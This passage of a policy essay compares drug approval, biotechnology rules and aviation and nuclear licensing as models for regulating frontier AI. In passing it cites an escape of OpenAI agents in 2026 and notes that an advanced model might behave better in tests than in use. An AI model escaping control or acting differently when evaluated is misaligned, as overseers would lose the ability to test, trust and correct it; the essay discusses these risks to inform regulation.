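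### What the delay costs

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman found that American drug companies had introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments, and about 16 a year afterwards. He used the growth of the drug market to estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He also argued that ineffective drugs had not been much of a problem, because doctors soon stopped prescribing them. He concluded that the amendments had cost patients far more than they saved them.

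The FDA's later review is fairly strong evidence against the second of these claims. If a third of the earlier drugs did nothing, then part of the fall after 1962 came from the law keeping out ineffective drugs, and a count of new drugs overstates the loss. New drugs were also becoming scarcer elsewhere. In 1978, the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that research productivity had fallen in both countries, though considerably more in the United States. That suggests the law did reduce the number of new drugs, as Peltzman argued, but did not cause the whole fall.

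Javorsky supports an FDA for AI and works at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, but she concedes that the longer record is poor. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She names regulators' growing aversion to risk as a key cause. A decline that steady over 60 years probably has several causes, one being that researchers found the easier drugs first.

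Other critics compared approval dates. The pharmacologist William Wardell found in the early 1970s that new medicines tended to reach British patients well before American ones, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". Beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure, are the standard example. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after European patients could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until the later 1970s. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), from the newsletter Out of Control, cites estimates that the beta-blocker delays cost thousands of lives a year.

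Critics of the FDA say it makes this mistake systematically. When officials approve a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. But people who die because a good drug was delayed never learn that it could have saved them, and nobody blames the agency. Out of Control calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore demand too much evidence.

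Patients sometimes do know which treatments they are waiting for, and for that reason more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988. More funding also shortened the drug lag. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund reviews, and the FDA says that Americans now get new drugs as fast as anyone in the world, or faster. The AI Now Institute points out a drawback, which is that the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews.

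### Too strict or too lax?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tried to replace this argument with a calculation in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). By convention, a drug passes a trial if a useless drug would have had no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of doing as well. A stricter threshold lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more good ones, unless the trial gets bigger. The best threshold minimizes the expected cost of both mistakes:

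expected cost = *P*(useless) · α · *C*<sub>bad</sub> + *P*(works) · β · *C*<sub>missed</sub>

Here α is the chance of approving a useless drug, β is the chance of rejecting one that works, and the two *C*s are the harm each mistake does to patients. The three researchers estimated these harms from data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

They found that the best threshold depends on the disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, it was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times as lax as the convention. For prostate cancer, which many patients survive for years, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the convention was too lax.

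Critics of the FDA can cite the first result, but at that threshold about one useless pancreatic cancer drug in four would pass its trial. The calculation also assumes that the threshold doesn't affect which drugs companies submit. If a useless drug had a one-in-four chance of reaching the market, companies would have a reason to submit more such drugs and to learn less about each one beforehand. The FDA's veto leads companies to produce evidence partly because approval is hard to get.

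The FDA has traditionally wanted two large trials, which is a much stricter standard than one. A useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner and one of his senior officials announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the new default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) argued that biologists now understand drugs well enough to judge them in other ways, and that a second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

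Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Makary resigned later in the year, and by July his temporary successor was retreating from policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to a RAPS headline (*Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*). It is unclear how firmly the one-trial default still stands.

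### The same calculation for an AI model

Suppose a new AI model would be worth $100 million a day to its users, over and above the models they already have. A regulator takes 60 days to review it, which costs those users $6 billion. The review is meant to prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm. It pays for itself if

Δ*p* × $1 trillion > $6 billion, or Δ*p* > 0.006,

where Δ*p* is the amount by which the review cuts the chance of disaster. The break-even point is 0.6 percentage points. Whether a review reaches it depends both on how dangerous the model is and on how good the reviewers are:

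| Chance of disaster without review | Share of disasters the review prevents | Cut in the chance (percentage points) | Expected benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Half | 1.0 | $10 billion | +$4 billion |
| 1% | Three quarters | 0.75 | $7.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| 1% | Half | 0.5 | $5 billion | −$1 billion |
| 0.1% | All | 0.1 | $1 billion | −$5 billion |

If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, even a perfect review is worth waiting only up to ten days for, not 60. These figures also leave out the cost of the tests a developer would run before applying. Carpenter and Ezell note that for drugs, those tests cost much more than the agency's decision does.

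Two people could agree on every other number here, yet one might think the review cuts the risk by 2 percentage points and value it at $20 billion, while the other thinks it cuts the risk by 0.01 points, values it at $100 million and considers it a colossal waste. No existing test could show which of them is right.

Drug regulators have the same problem in a much milder form. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular side effect, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Rarer harms turn up only after sale. An AI regulator could not estimate the risk of a disaster this way, because nobody can release the same frontier model 3,000 times.

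### Where approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell ask which features of the drug industry make approval work, and whether frontier AI shares them.

Approval before sale depends on the product staying the same. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so a drug regulator can combine evidence from all of them. Developers and their customers, however, keep changing AI models. They can retrain a model on new data (known as fine-tuning) or connect it to software that lets it do more, and either change can alter its risks. A regulator could not keep up if it required a new application for every change, but if it never required one, people could end up using a model quite different from the one it approved. The company that deploys a model may also not have built it, and may know too little about it to test it properly.

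Approval before sale may also come too late for AI. A failed drug harms nobody if it is never sold, but someone could steal a trained model or misuse it inside the company before its release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should also need approval for large training runs. The worry is not just theoretical, since a veto over releases would not have covered the OpenAI agents' escape in the summer of 2026. The FDA's practice offers a partial answer, because its control starts when a company applies to test a drug on people, years before it applies to sell it.

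The harms of AI are also less well understood than those of drugs. Toxicologists have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to detect it, how often it happens and what its consequences are. For frontier AI, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the known dangers (economists call this Knightian uncertainty), and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers may miss harms they have not imagined, and an advanced model might behave better in tests than in use.

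Finally, an unapproved drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a dangerous model built in a country with weak rules could do damage anywhere. Recalls also work badly for AI. In 1937 inspectors tracked down 234 gallons of elixir bottle by bottle, but once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no one can get the copies back. These differences make a purely national veto less effective, but they also make checking before release more important.

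Some features of the AI industry do favour approval. There are few leading developers, and training takes so much computing power that data centre operators may be able to detect it. But regulators know little about these companies compared with those in other industries. Carpenter and Ezell mention that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

They still see approval, with permission to proceed tied to required tests, as a possible goal for AI regulation. They would work toward it by learning from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, while researchers improve the tests. Drug regulation developed this way, starting with labels in 1906 and adding safety in 1938 and effectiveness in 1962. They admit that this plan has a weakness, because each of those steps followed a crisis that the country could recover from, and the worst AI disasters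 might not allow recovery.

### Does the evidence come first, or the veto?

The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. Like Carpenter and Ezell, it thinks FDA-style approval suits particular applications better than general-purpose models. But they see the lack of tests as an obstacle to approval, while the institute thinks requiring approval could lead to the tests being developed. It draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people did not know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies now keep much of what they know secret and have little incentive to investigate the rest. Putting the burden of proof on them would change that, and the resulting records would help courts and other agencies even if the regulator made mistakes.

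The history of drugs supports this only up to a point. Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the 1937 elixir was deadly, and medical journals had already reported that its solvent could damage the kidneys. Controlled trials also existed before Congress required them in 1962. In both cases the law made companies use methods that scientists already had. An AI regulator would be demanding proof that nobody yet knows how to provide, at least for catastrophic risks. A mandate would surely bring more money into the search for better tests, but it could not guarantee that they would be found in time for the next release.

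The institute also wants developers to prove that their systems are both safe and effective, because nobody can weigh risks against benefits without evidence of both. This seems right for software that screens job applicants or benefit claims, because the people being screened did not choose it and often don't know about it. It is less persuasive for a chatbot or a coding tool, because a programmer can usually see whether the code runs, whereas patients can't tell whether a pill cured them.

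### The critics of 2026

The idea of an FDA for AI came back in 2026, unexpectedly from the Trump administration. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering letting companies release advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon played this down. A federal bill, the MONITOR Act, contains an approval requirement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has compared the White House's handling of new models with the FDA.

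Out of Control's reply to Hassett argues that, besides the harm from delay, drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop while AI models are released and replaced in 10 to 15 months. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of those years are spent on discovery and trials, and the FDA's decision takes less than one. But even a six-month review would take up a large part of a model's useful life, and an AI equivalent of phase 3 trials would take up all of it.

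The article also warns that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and delays, over startups and university laboratories. Supporters largely accept that this is true of drugs. Javorsky writes that the cost of regulation prices out many small firms, including those that often make the breakthroughs. A regime that applied only to the most expensive models would spare most small developers, though it could still protect the leading companies from companies close to catching up.

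Its last objection is that AI systems produce speech, which American courts are very reluctant to let officials approve in advance. The AI Now Institute also treats this as an open problem, and suggests that a rule triggered by a product's sale might survive a court challenge more easily than one triggered by its marketing.

Instead of approval, *Out of Control* recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and a quick response to specific threats. It does not explain what would make a company hold back a profitable model after a bad test result, which is the problem the veto solves.

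A veto also makes everyone dependent on the agency that holds it. In November 2026 the FDA had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs after a mass departure of staff the year before, and the shortage was affecting drug companies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). On November 30, the government named another acting commissioner after withdrawing its nominee for the permanent post (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). New products have to wait when an approval agency loses staff, whereas restaurants stay open and are inspected less often when their inspectorate does. In the AI example, each extra 30 days would cost another $3 billion, whether or not the model was dangerous.

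## Engineered organisms: America used existing agencies, Europe built a new regime

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Governments then had to decide whether this technique, known as recombinant DNA, needed its own law. The United States decided it didn't, while the European Community, later the EU, decided it did. This is the closest precedent for deciding whether AI needs its own regulatory regime, because both governments faced the same technology and could read the same science. It also partly tests Katja Grace's guess that governments would intervene if companies were breeding new kinds of creature.

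### Asilomar and the first rules

In 1973 a group of the scientists themselves voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. They worried, for example, that altering a harmless bacterium might accidentally make it highly infectious. In July 1974 an academy panel called for a pause in some experiments. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause.

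The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) concluded that most of the work could resume behind suitable barriers. It urged caution because even the experts found the hazards extremely difficult to evaluate. The participants sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. Scientists at the lowest level wore lab coats and didn't eat at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. For riskier work they also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments had to wait, including any that cloned the genes for toxins. The participants wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved.

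The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were binding only on research the NIH paid for, but other federal agencies soon imposed them on their own grant holders, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered going further, with bills in 1977 and 1978 that ranged from a complete moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories. Two got through committee, but neither chamber voted on any of them. Several states and local governments passed rules of their own.

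These fears soon eased. By 1978 the NIH had found its original guidelines stricter than necessary, and in 1981 it exempted research using a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies. That year David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, proposed with a colleague that the guidelines become a voluntary code. The NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions receiving NIH money.

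If Congress had passed a licensing law in 1977, it would have written into statute worries that many scientists gave up within five years, which is a fair argument against legislating early. But those worries could have grown instead, and without a law the government would have had no power over a private laboratory that ignored the guidelines.

### America: three agencies and no new law

By 1984 companies were preparing to put engineered organisms into fields and shops, and the White House set up a working group to decide who should oversee them. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. It said some microbes needed extra rules, but agencies could write those under powers they already had.

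The working group had two main reasons for relying on existing laws. First, they could protect the public sooner than new legislation and would give the industry more certainty. Second, a single statute looked unworkable because engineered products would include foods, drugs, pesticides and much else, which different agencies already regulated. The group also wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry".

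A product's use therefore determines who reviews it. The FDA handles food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles pesticides and many microbes, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to plants. If two agencies have authority over a product, one of them leads. Regulators are supposed to look at a product's traits and risks, whatever process made it. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*, the policy rested on the assumption that genetic engineering posed no special risks as a process.

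The principle was hard to apply through old laws. USDA's powers cover plant pests (organisms that injure plants), but most engineered crops are not plant pests. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) got around this by regulating any engineered organism made using a plant pest. In the 1980s this covered nearly every engineered crop, because scientists usually inserted genes using a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants.

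But this trigger depends on how an organism is made, which wasn't supposed to matter under the framework. *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the agency released an ornamental red marigold from its rules in October 2026. Yet in 2016 the agency had told a Pennsylvania scientist that he needed no permission for an edible mushroom he had edited to brown more slowly, because it contained no plant-pest DNA.

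The American system has other gaps. A developer can petition APHIS to stop regulating a crop by showing that it is no more of a plant pest than the ordinary version. If the agency agrees, it must grant the petition and can no longer regulate the crop, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). It can't refuse on the grounds of some other kind of harm. The FDA's consultations on food from engineered plants are voluntary. The National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) considered whether all the products expected over the next five to ten years would fit the three agencies' categories, and who would regulate any that didn't.

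### Europe: engineering as the trigger

The European Community passed Directive 90/220 in 1990, and the EU later replaced it with Directive 2001/18. Under both, nobody may release a genetically modified organism (GMO) without official consent, and the developer must submit an assessment of the environmental risks. Roughly, a GMO is an organism whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. Since 2003, the EU has also required labels on engineered food and records that trace it through the supply chain.

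These requirements apply to any genetically engineered plant, whatever its traits. The law exempted older breeding methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, because breeders had relied on them for decades. As a result, two plants with the same mutation could face very different rules.

This became a serious problem once scientists could edit individual letters of DNA with tools such as CRISPR. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover the newer methods, so a plant with one tiny edit needed full GMO approval. Three years later the European Commission concluded that the law was not fit for purpose for some of these plants. Officials also could not reliably enforce it, because no laboratory test can tell an edited plant from a naturally mutated one if their DNA is identical.

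### What the two systems produced

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the EU approved no new engineered crops. Several governments had said they would block approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay, but it did not decide whether the crops were safe.

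Engineered varieties cover more than 90 per cent of American land planted with corn, soybeans and cotton, while European farmers grow only one engineered crop, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain. But the EU has approved dozens of engineered crops for import, and European livestock eat a great deal of engineered soy.

Costs are harder to compare. The consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed large seed companies in 2011 and found that bringing an engineered trait to market cost an average of $136 million over 13 years. Regulation accounted for about a quarter of that. But these companies sell around the world and need approval in several places, so the cost can't be attributed to either system alone.

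The form of the law does not entirely explain the gap in planting either. European shoppers distrusted engineered food, and governments sometimes voted against crops that the EU's own food safety authority had judged safe. Existing agencies might well have faced the same pressure. Still, an approval regime gave opponents an obvious place to stop a crop, even for reasons unrelated to safety.

The American system also had an embarrassing failure. In 1998 the EPA licensed StarLink, a corn that makes its own insecticide, for animal feed only, because it could not rule out that people might be allergic to the insecticidal protein. The restriction depended on farmers, grain elevators and food companies to keep the corn out of human food, and the EPA did not oversee most of them. In September 2000 campaigners found traces of StarLink in taco shells, and companies had to recall about 300 products.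 Federal scientists later tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink was responsible.

A National Academies committee that reviewed the safety of engineered crops in 2016 found no substantiated evidence that those on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It did find that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major agricultural problem, linked to heavy use of herbicides on crops that tolerate them. On this evidence, Europe's extra caution probably prevented little harm to health, though nobody could have known that in 1990.

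### Both sides rewrite their rules

In 2020, USDA tried to fix its test for which plants to regulate. Its new rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, and the average time for some reviews fell to about 41 days. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and edited plants would "escape any oversight". In December 2024, a federal court struck down the rule because APHIS, the USDA agency that issued it, had broken the law on how agencies make rules. The decision restored the old system.

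APHIS has reviewed petitions under that system ever since. In August 2026 it deregulated an American chestnut that university scientists had engineered to tolerate the blight that wiped out most of the species (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). In May, USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) stated that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks from engineered plants, and asked the public whether USDA should keep separate rules for them.

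Europe moved in the same direction by passing a new law. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates a category of edited plants that the EU will treat as ordinary ones once officials confirm they qualify. Each edit may replace or insert no more than 20 letters of DNA, but may delete any number. A plant may have up to three such edits in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and up to 20 for each copy of its genome. Bread wheat has six copies, so its limit is 120. Separate conditions cover genes taken from plants that breeders could have crossed with the edited one. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide can't qualify.

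The new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The table shows how four plants would fare.

| How the developer made the plant | USDA, under the rules in force in 2026 | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutations from radiation or chemicals | No GMO review | Exempt | Exempt |
| An edit of 10 DNA letters, using no plant-pest material | Usually no review | GMO approval | Official check, then treated as an ordinary plant |
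| The same size of edit, for herbicide tolerance | Usually no review | GMO approval | GMO approval |
| A gene from an unrelated species, inserted with a plant-pest bacterium | Permit or notification for trials, then a petition | GMO approval | GMO approval |

The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the European change as a move towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up, which is close to what the US government intended in 1986. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change in EU GMO rules for three decades. But Europe has kept its dedicated regime, which still covers engineered animals and microbes. It would also cover the engineered American chestnut, which carries a gene from wheat.

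Critics think the EU has gone too far. The campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe objects to "invisible and undetectable" plants that will need no labelling or tracing at all, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026). That is true of the food, but the seeds must carry a label. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* notes that the plants will also appear in a public database.

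The limit of 20 letters has the same weakness as a compute threshold for AI. A plant with 21 inserted letters is no more dangerous than one with 20, but officials can count letters more easily than they can measure danger. The EU partly compensated by excluding two traits by name.

Europe will have taken ten years to get from the court ruling to a working reform, which supports the complaint that dedicated regimes are slow to adapt. America has hardly done better. President Trump ordered agencies to modernise their biotechnology rules in 2019 and President Biden did the same in 2022, but USDA still uses its rules from before 2020.

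### Should sector regulators handle AI?

Konstantine Arkoudas, a computer scientist, argues for sector regulators in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*. He thinks governments should regulate problems rather than technologies, much as the law punishes stabbing but lets people make knives. America already regulates software this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees the programs that control reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees those that control aircraft, and nobody wants a regulator for software in general. Arkoudas considers a single FDA for algorithms, of the kind Tutt proposed, completely impractical. Britain also relies on existing regulators for AI, and Guha and co-authors have objected to an AI "super-regulator".

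Arkoudas also argued, in about 2024, that ordinary software errors had done far more damage than AI. That may have been true, but a short record without disasters provides very little evidence about the rare, very large harms that the economic argument for a regime depends on.

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, reach a similar position for a different reason. Systems that predict one thing, such as whether a borrower will repay, raise much the same worries about fairness wherever people use them, so one law can sensibly cover them. A generative model might write a children's story, a contract or a computer program, which raise very different worries. A rule for all of these uses has to rely on technical features such as computing power, which are often poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes rules "broad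 in scope, but shallow in substance", and would rather regulate uses and their effects. One of the paper's four authors works at Microsoft Research.

The biotechnology case supports part of this. APHIS already employed experts in plant disease, and the FDA employed experts in food and drugs. A new biotechnology agency would have had to hire the same kinds of expert. Much the same is true of AI in hospitals or aircraft.

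The evidence is weaker for the claim that sector regulators avoid duplicate rules. In June 2026, forty years after the framework, USDA sent the White House a draft rule that would exempt plants and microbes already subject to EPA regulation, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). Throughout those forty years, some developers had answered to both agencies, while the edited mushroom needed no permission from USDA. When a government divides a technology among existing laws, the overlaps and gaps depend on how legislators wrote those laws long before the technology existed.

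The bigger difficulty is that a frontier model belongs to no sector. In 1986 the White House treated genetic engineering's wide range of uses as a reason against a single law, and supporters of an AI regulator now treat AI's wide range of uses as a reason for one. Both can be right. An engineered tomato is sold as a food, so it is obvious which agency should review it, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a flaw in it can affect all of them.

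The closest biological equivalent to such a model is the recombinant DNA technique, which could also lead to almost any product. America never left the technique to sector regulators. The NIH guidelines applied to experiments based on the method used, whether the intended product was insulin or a better tomato, and they remained in force after 1986. The scientists at Asilomar mainly feared that something would escape from a laboratory, before there was any product for a food or drug regulator to inspect.

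AI has risks at that stage too, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed. So anyone who cites American biotechnology as a precedent for leaving AI to sector regulators omits half of the system, which was a set of rules for one technology and a dedicated committee to maintain them.

That half would be hard to copy for AI. The NIH could enforce its guidelines because researchers needed its money, but the leading AI developers get their money from investors and customers. To gain the same control over AI laboratories, a government would have to pass a statute, which would create most of a safety regime.

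### Crops turned out to be safe

America's approach worked reasonably well largely because its main assumption was correct. Engineering a plant does not seem to make it more dangerous than breeding one, so it didn't matter much that a mushroom went unreviewed or that StarLink got into taco shells. If one engineered crop in a hundred had been seriously harmful, the same gaps could have been disastrous, and people would probably now remember Europe's halt as good judgement.

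Nobody can make that assumption about AI. A crop that has been safe for 20 years is still much the same, so its record is good evidence about next year's harvest. But each new frontier model can do things that earlier ones couldn't, so the safety record of earlier models is weaker evidence about the next one. Developers also want their models to become more capable and act more independently, while seed companies have had no comparable aim for their crops.

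AI may also turn out to be like engineered crops, and a dedicated regime could then be as burdensome as Europe's, with as little benefit. That would matter less if regulators could easily loosen the rules. In 1978 the NIH added a revision procedure to its guidelines. It published each proposed change at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee debated it in public, and the director decided. The NIH loosened and republished the guidelines three times in the next three years. Europe had written its trigger for regulation into legislation, so it needed a new law to change it.

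## Aircraft and reactors: two licensing regimes with different results

Airliners and nuclear reactors both need government approval before anyone can use them, and officials get involved long before either is built. Flying became far safer while airlines grew enormously. American reactors also have a good safety record, but after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nobody in the United States started building a new one for about 30 years. Supporters of an AI regulator tend to cite aircraft, and Dario Amodei has called for a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Opponents tend to cite reactors.

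### Three approvals for every airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, the factory that makes it and each individual plane.

Approval of the design, known as the type certificate, involves the most work. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the steps. The manufacturer briefs the agency and applies, and the two sides settle which rules the design must meet. If the design has a feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it. The manufacturer then proposes how to show that the design meets each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA decides whether those methods are sound. FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the design, and a long series of ground and flight tests follows.

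The production certificate lets the manufacturer make copies of the approved design once the FAA has audited its quality controls. Each plane also needs an airworthiness certificate. According to eCFR, the government's online rulebook, an airworthiness approval certifies that an aircraft matches its approved design and "is in a condition for safe operation". The FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that a company with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate for each new plane without proving anything further.

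Many of the tests are physical, and anyone can see whether the aircraft passed. The wings must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Everyone aboard a full aircraft must be able to get out within 90 seconds using only half the exits.

Other dangers are too rare to test directly. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts they can test. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours, and the plane is in danger only if two such sensors fail in the same hour. The chance is then

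10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

or once in 10 billion hours, which meets the standard. A plane that relied on one sensor would miss the standard by a factor of 10,000. The calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently of each other.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, investigates plane crashes. Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s so that investigators could criticise the regulator without criticising their own employer. The board publishes its findings and recommends changes. It cannot issue rules, but the FAA has to respond to its recommendations.

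### How much safer flying became

Between 1968 and 1977, airline passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed each time they boarded a plane, according to the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett. The risk fell to 1 in 7.9 million between 2008 and 2017, and to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk in the last period was about 39 times lower than in the first, even though the last period included both of the 737 MAX crashes described below.

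Regulation is not the only reason flying became safer. Engines, weather forecasts and flight simulators improved over the same years. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which scare off customers and destroy expensive aircraft. No country has run a large airline industry without a regulator, so there is no unregulated safety record for comparison.

Some of the improvement is clearly linked to particular rules. After an airliner and a small plane collided over a Los Angeles suburb in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft nearby. Airlines might have bought it anyway, but probably later, and it works best when everyone has it.

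### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on the agency's behalf. Boeing calls these employees authorized representatives. This arrangement failed on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new version of the Airbus A320. It put larger engines on the 737, a design the FAA had first certified in 1967. The engines made the plane less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the plane had two.

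The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat identified the problem and told the crew how to disable the system. The captain's maintenance notes didn't mention this. The next day, a different crew flew the same plane and struggled to control it as MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. It crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a faulty sensor caused an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX to crash six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

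Some of Boeing's authorized representatives had known about the danger for years. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about this test, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact", and a representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 and 2016 representatives raised concerns inside Boeing, including about relying on one sensor, but Boeing did not properly address them.

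In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed, but they did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

The representatives worked for Boeing, and in a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure". In a later survey of FAA safety staff, 43 per cent of those who replied thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49 per cent believed that nobody would address safety concerns. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts, in one case over lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787, and called the result regulatory capture.

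Other official inquiries partly agreed. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. Indonesian investigators blamed the design, but also maintenance and the crew. However, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system, including delegation, was effective.

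Congress mostly sided with the critics but kept delegation. Under a law it passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review new safety-critical features itself before it can delegate their certification.

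The law also required a modern cockpit alert system on airliners certified after 2022. Boeing had earlier persuaded the FAA that installing one on the 737 MAX would cost too much. When two more versions of the plane missed the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

After the crashes, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because bolts were missing. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates.

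### The agency that promoted reactors and policed them

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage companies to build reactors and also make sure the reactors were safe. Critics said the first job interfered with the second. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving research and promotion to what later became the Energy Department and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The FAA had a similar double role until 1996, when Congress removed its duty to promote aviation.

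Under the NRC's traditional process, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and then a separate licence to run it. This gives the regulator two chances to stop a dangerous plant, but a company can spend billions on a plant it may never use. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never ran at more than 5 per cent of full power, after state and county officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for both approvals together.

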